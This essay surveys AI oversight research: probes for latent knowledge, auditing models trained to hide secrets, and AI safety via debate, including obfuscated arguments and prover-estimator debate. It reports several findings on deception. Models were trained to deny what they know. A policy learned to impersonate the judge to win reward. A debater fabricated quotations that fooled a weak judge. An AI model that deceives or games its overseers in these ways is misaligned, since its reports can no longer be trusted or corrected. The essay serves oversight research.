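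In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model called Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 yes-or-no questions about validity, scoring exactly 50 per cent. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to tell the valid cases from the invalid ones. The probe was right 89.8 per cent of the time. Given one valid and one invalid case at random, it would rank the valid one higher about 96 per cent of the time, even though it had been trained on problems with different structures. A method that used only the wording would do so about 76 per cent of the time.

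The model's internal states therefore contained information that its answers did not. But the labels came from people who knew which cases were valid, so the truth and the belief of a competent judge were the same on these questions, and the probe could be tracking either. Its high score doesn't show what it would do if the judges were wrong.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) comes closer to separating two kinds of reporter. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a maths problem had a solution, and another to predict whether the model would say it did. They then tested whether they could use the patterns the probes found to correct a model that failed to recognise an unsolvable problem. The two probes separate the truth from what the model says, but catching a human simulator requires separating the truth from what the judges believe, which is impossible on problems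 where the judges are right. The study also used the true answer as a stand-in for what the model knew, so it would have had no label for a problem that no mathematician had settled.

Researchers can also know the right answer by training it into the model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that assumed the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret. The most effective techniques didn't require looking inside the model. The researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model finish it, which often revealed what it would deny when asked directly.

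As with planted hints, the experimenters could score a guess without relying on what the model reported. But they could plant only something they understood. An auditor who is good at uncovering "the user is a woman" may do much worse with a fact people have no words for, and nobody would know whether the auditor's guess was correct.

Other methods train the model itself to disclose more. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second personality that can draw on the model's internal states and report what the main one leaves out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under several levels of oversight, then asks it to answer as it would for an "ideal" evaluator. This makes ingenious use of the difference between weak and strong judges, but no label ever comes from the ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It might answer as it would for someone who knows where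 the diamond is, or as it would for an extremely careful person watching the same false picture.

Researchers can also look for truth without using labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites Burns and colleagues, who found internal patterns related to truth this way in 2022. Their method doesn't have to copy the judges' mistakes. But what a sensible person would believe may form as orderly a pattern as what is true. Christiano and colleagues warn that someone looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one that represents people's belief that the diamond is there. They think the neuron's connections to other neurons might reveal the difference. That would be harder if the diamond corresponded to a complicated pattern across the whole network, because many interpretations could fit.

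One fairer test would train a reporter on labels from people who see only the camera and score it against labels from people who can walk into the vault. Christiano and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind, with weaker training data and "held out overseers". A reporter that imitated the first group would fail, but one that imitated the second would pass. Passing would therefore show only that the reporter goes beyond its training labels, as far as the better-informed judges can tell.

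### Bringing systems into human practices

If a system can satisfy every test its judges set, a Wittgensteinian might object that the tests are too narrow. People learn rules by growing up in a practice, not by having someone mark their answers right or wrong a few thousand times. They learn from the practice what others will accept as following a rule in situations nobody has described. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, argue that AI developers should make use of this way of learning.

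They start from Wittgenstein's point that no rule fully determines its own use, and suggest that people mostly follow instructions the same way because they share psychological tendencies, social training and a culture. A machine lacks this background, so an instruction that seems clear to a person can go badly wrong. In their example, a powerful system told to reduce the number of people with cancer poisons the water supply. A literal reading of the task allows this, but hardly anyone brought up among people would take it that way.

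Writing more precise instructions helps, but Perez Escobar and Sarikaya think it can never be enough. They therefore recommend that developers control the psychological, social and cultural factors when assembling training data and setting limits on a system's behaviour. They argue that techniques which already work fit their framework, but this is weak evidence, because a framework can fit successful techniques after the fact without helping anyone find new ones. Their diagnosis is still plausible, since language models trained on a vast record of human life are much less likely to misread the order about cancer than a program that follows instructions literally.

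The proposal is less helpful with the diamond, because the human simulator hasn't misunderstood the question. Christiano and colleagues count a counterexample only if the model understands how people use the relevant words, for instance because it can predict what they would say about many kinds of imaginary cases. The human simulator does this extremely well. Further training in how people talk about diamonds, vaults and cameras would make it better at predicting what they will believe.

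Perez Escobar and Sarikaya also define alignment in terms of performance rather than inner states. They have good Wittgensteinian reasons for this, and it means they don't have to decide whether a machine thinks. But the two reporters perform identically in every case that can be checked, so developers can prefer the direct translator before a theft happens only if they care how it arrives at its answers.

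They do recognise that human practice can be a bad thing to learn from. A system that learns from past expert decisions may repeat the experts' prejudices, such as a bias against job applicants with female-sounding names, and make them look objective. When people discover a bias like this, they can correct it, because they have other evidence about the applicants. The human simulator's mistakes are harder to correct because, by definition, its judges would make the same ones.

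A defender of the proposal could reply that human practices include more than giving verdicts. People also learn to distrust a single camera, to say "I don't know", and to tell the truth when a lie would be more welcome, as a witness in court is expected to do. Training a reporter in these habits seems worthwhile and might make direct translation more likely. But people enforce these habits by catching liars, and a reporter can be caught only when somebody can discover what happened. A human simulator would therefore learn to tell the truth in the cases that people can check.

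## Debates between models before judges who know less

A reporter that tells its judges what they would have believed anyway goes undetected when nobody present knows more than they do, but another copy of the same system might know more. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei 2018) proposes training two models by having them argue with each other before a human judge. Both models see a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

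"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought of passports, but she only has to decide whether Bob is right about the express service. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of covering everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali would still be a better answer than Alaska.

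The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They compare debate to Go, where a novice cannot judge a champion's move but can count the score after two champions finish the game. In a small experiment, two programs competed to convince a simple classifier that an image showed a particular handwritten digit. The classifier saw only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when the debaters chose them.

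### Twenty rounds to find one entry

Suppose a company's ledger has 1,048,576 entries, each a payment in or out, and Alice and Bob disagree about the closing balance. The judge could add up the entries herself, but at ten seconds an entry and eight hours a day, it would take her about a year.

Everyone agrees on the opening balance. In the first round, Alice states the balance halfway through, after entry 524,288. If Bob accepts it, the mistake must be in the second half of the ledger, and if he rejects it, there must be a mistake in the first half. Either way, the debaters now have a stretch of 524,288 entries with a starting balance they agree on and a final balance they dispute. Alice then states the balance in the middle of that stretch, and they continue in the same way:

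| Rounds completed | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

After 20 rounds, one entry is left, a deposit of 57. Both debaters agree the balance before it was 68. Alice says the balance afterwards was 125, and Bob says it was 115. The judge adds 68 and 57 and declares Alice the winner.

If Alice had lied about the closing balance, a Bob who knew every correct balance could have caught her by accepting each of her halfway balances that was right and rejecting each that was wrong. The disputed stretch would then always begin with a correct balance and end with a false one, so the last entry left would be one that Alice had added up wrongly. If she tells the truth throughout, Bob has no such entry to show the judge. Doubling the length of the ledger would add only one round.

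Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s logic gates can answer a question, a judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of a suitable debate. With base-2 logarithms, as is usual in this field, that is 23 bits for a circuit of 1,048,576 gates.

### A limited judge and unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues put the general point in terms of computational complexity. Their judge, H, can do only calculations whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On her own, she can answer the questions in a class called P. If a model can show her a solution to check, such as a factor of a large number, she can also settle those in NP. In a debate where Alice makes one statement x about the question q and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win if

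∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means that Alice can say something that will make the judge find in her favour, whatever Bob replies. If the number of rounds of statement and reply can also grow as a power of the question's length, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer could answer with a limited amount of memory, however long it took. They include which side would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both played perfectly, and how many primes there are below a number with 300 digits.

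The theorem strictly limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. It assumes that the debaters play optimally, so in the ledger example Bob has to know the correct balance at every halfway point. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to answer everything in PSPACE. They add that the halving method works only for deterministic computations, because two honest debaters could report different results if each step involved chance.

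*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that an honest model can win with limited computing power. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the ledger, they would have to write out every balance, and halving was attractive because it made that unnecessary.

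### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano raised the main objection to debate in *Debate update*. In their tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution to this problem of "obfuscated arguments".

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose Alice falsely claims that 8,051 is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob picks the range that contains 83, and after a few more rounds the judge divides 8,051 by 83 and gets 97. Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. Both debaters can quickly test whether it is prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Bob therefore knows that one of Alice's ranges contains a factor,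 but he has to guess which. If a flaw were hidden this way in one of 1,048,576 steps, 20 rounds of guessing would lead him to it in about one in a million debates.

The judge cannot solve this by rejecting every long argument in which Bob fails to find a mistake, because some of these arguments will be sound. If she accepts them all, Alice can win with false ones. She cannot tell the sound arguments from the false ones, because every step she looks at seems fine in both. The ledger avoids this problem because a debater can work out any balance by adding up the entries before it. With the large number, the debaters can tell that the whole claim is false but not which part of it is.

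### Putting a probability on every part

In the reply that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, called prover–estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and divides that part in turn. When they reach a part that a person can judge, Alice receives

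d × (v − p)

where p is Bob's probability, d is 1 if she called it too low and −1 if she called it too high, and v is 1 if the judge finds the part true and 0 if not. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds she can earn smaller amounts by showing that Bob's probabilities don't fit together.

Suppose Alice divides her false claim about the large number into ten parts, each covering a different range, and neither debater has any idea which range contains the smaller factor. Bob can give the whole claim a probability of 0 and each part a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are consistent because he expects exactly one part to be false. If the judge could settle each part directly, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten by calling 0.9 too low and lose 0.9 the other time, so she would break even on average. She would also break even by calling it too high. She can gain on average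 only if she knows something about the parts that Bob's probabilities leave out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth, and that he needs not much more computing power than she uses, provided she divides each claim into only a few parts.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer every question that her way of dividing the claim could raise, and if her argument is stable, which means that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do, ρ is 4. In an argument with ten steps that all have to be right, ρ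 is 10, since ten separate flaws, each with a 1 per cent chance, could add up to a 10 per cent chance that the argument fails.

Bob can defeat an unstable argument by assigning low probabilities, even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since a false argument of the same form would look the same. But the drawback is serious for long chains of reasoning. If Alice proves her closing balance by halving the ledger 20 times, ρ is 2 at each stage, and the theorem guarantees her an average reward of only 1/2²¹, about one two-millionth. The method is much better suited to claims that rest on many independent pieces of evidence than to long mathematical proofs, for which people can use a proof assistant.

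If both conditions hold for nearly all the questions and training reaches the kind of equilibrium the theory describes, the prover will nearly always answer correctly. The first version's definition of stability led to an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. Three other researchers found the mistake and are now co-authors.

Training may not reach such an equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators on questions about long passages, and the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. However, they started from a model with only a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence about more capable debaters.

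### Judges who could not see the text

Most of the early successes came from experiments in which researchers weakened the judge by hiding a text from her. The debaters had read a short story, and the judge had to answer a question about it from their arguments and quotations. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in this situation, and that the judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar benefit from training the debaters, again with judges who saw the story only through quotations.

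Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Consultancy can be a weak baseline. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge in one early experiment believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer it argued for. Later work on training debaters therefore used a better calibrated judge, and debate still did better than consultancy.

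A person who hasn't seen a document can judge a claim about it once a debater shows her the right paragraph, but someone who can't follow a proof may already have every line of it in front of her. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested several kinds of gap between judges and debaters. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer without one. *Confirmation bias* (2026) also casts doubt on earlier successes with simple methods of this kind. Its reanalysis concludes that the human evaluators probably knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

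### Judges who could see everything

Carro and colleagues hid nothing. They asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers ran the same test on weaker language models, and 507 people took part across all the versions of the experiment. These are some of the results:

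| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks because this group happened to start well below half. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing again at random would have tended to improve the score, and if all 92 people had tossed coins after the debate, they would have got at least 53 right about 9 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger for groups. When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.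 Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

Larger panels of language models did no better than small ones, as one would expect if the models shared many of their errors. The panels' discussions also give some reason to doubt that lies are harder to defend than the truth. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority changed their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent for judges in a mistaken minority. In panels of different models, mistaken judges changed their answer more often than correct ones, at 27.8 per cent compared with 11.1 per cent.

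Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They scored the judges by giving equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, and in the other two there was no detectable difference.

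In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which the program would fail, and the judge could then work through the program with that input. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as testimony to be summarised. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so one good criticism was about as useful as a full debate.

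Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checked the consensus they reached. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 per cent on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. The comparison used only one pair of debaters.

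### Training with the verdicts

Irving and colleagues wanted to use the verdicts to train the debaters, which gives them an incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with competition-style mathematics problems. One model, playing Alice, wrote solutions. A weaker model judged whether her final answers were right, and its verdicts were her reward. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised each solution and earned more when the judge rejected it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

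Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, whereas with Bob it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and the peak without Bob.

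The gain in peak accuracy is small, but preventing the later decline matters more, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticisms. In preliminary experiments without a limit, they grew longer and longer, and he won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, fooling the judge is the default outcome of training by debate.

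### What a verdict certifies

The judge in the ledger debate has established that 68 and 57 make 125, and therefore that Bob misstated a balance. She has not checked the closing balance. She accepts Alice's figure because a capable opponent would have led her to any mistake in it. Her verdict is therefore only as reliable as Bob's ability to find mistakes. If both debaters are copies of one model and make the same mistake in entry 300,000, Bob will accept the false balance and the judge will never see that entry. KataGo's blind spot survived its games against itself for a similar reason.

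The judge sees only the part of the stated reason that the debaters disputed. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, she ruled only on the final answer, so a solution with a bad argument and a correct answer deserved to win. A debate reveals even less about how a debater reached the answer. Alice might have read the closing balance off a bank statement and worked out the halfway balances only when Bob challenged her. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats success in debates as only one of four things developers would have to show. They would also need evidence that a model that debates well is mostly honest, that it will remain so in use, and that the people relying on it can tolerate some errors.

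Debate still preserves much of what practice-based accounts consider important. The rules are public, anyone can read the transcript, and a debater has to defend what it has said or lose. This resembles Brandom's picture, in which people keep track of each other's commitments and challenge them. But debate changes what the judges have to agree on. In the dispute over the ledger, they need to agree that halving it is a fair way to settle the matter, that both sides had a chance to object, and that 68 and 57 make 125. They don't need an opinion on the closing balance. Their agreement has some value because they can check all of these points for themselves.

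### Steps that nobody can judge

In its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute describes the aim of such methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". Checking a ledger reduces to checking sums, but many questions don't reduce to anything so simple. Suppose two models disagree about whether a patient has cancer, and the dispute narrows to whether a shadow on a scan looks more like a tumour or a scar. If the models read scans better than any radiologist, nobody can judge that last step. The models could divide it further, into the millions of multiplications inside the network that classified the shadow, and a person could check any one of these. But that would only confirm what the network had computed, not whether the patient has cancer.

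Sometimes people can judge the last step of a debate but consistently get it wrong. In a comment on this problem, Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a very large computation that relies on human judgement at many points. If those judgements are systematically biased, the full computation may give the wrong answer, and a perfectly conducted debate will then reach the same wrong answer faster. He thinks a well-designed procedure could withstand some kinds of systematic error, but considers this a big unsolved issue.

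In other cases each step is easy but combining them is hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may fail on research questions without clear-cut answers because it has no good way of combining correlated evidence. Ten studies might all find a drug safe, and a judge could check that each reports its results accurately. But if eight used the same hospital's records, perhaps nobody knows how much to discount them.

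Finally, the debaters may disagree about something the judge cannot observe. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that stays hidden. One debater says heads, the other says tails, and no argument can help her choose. The same problem arises with the diamond in the vault if a thief has tampered with every sensor.
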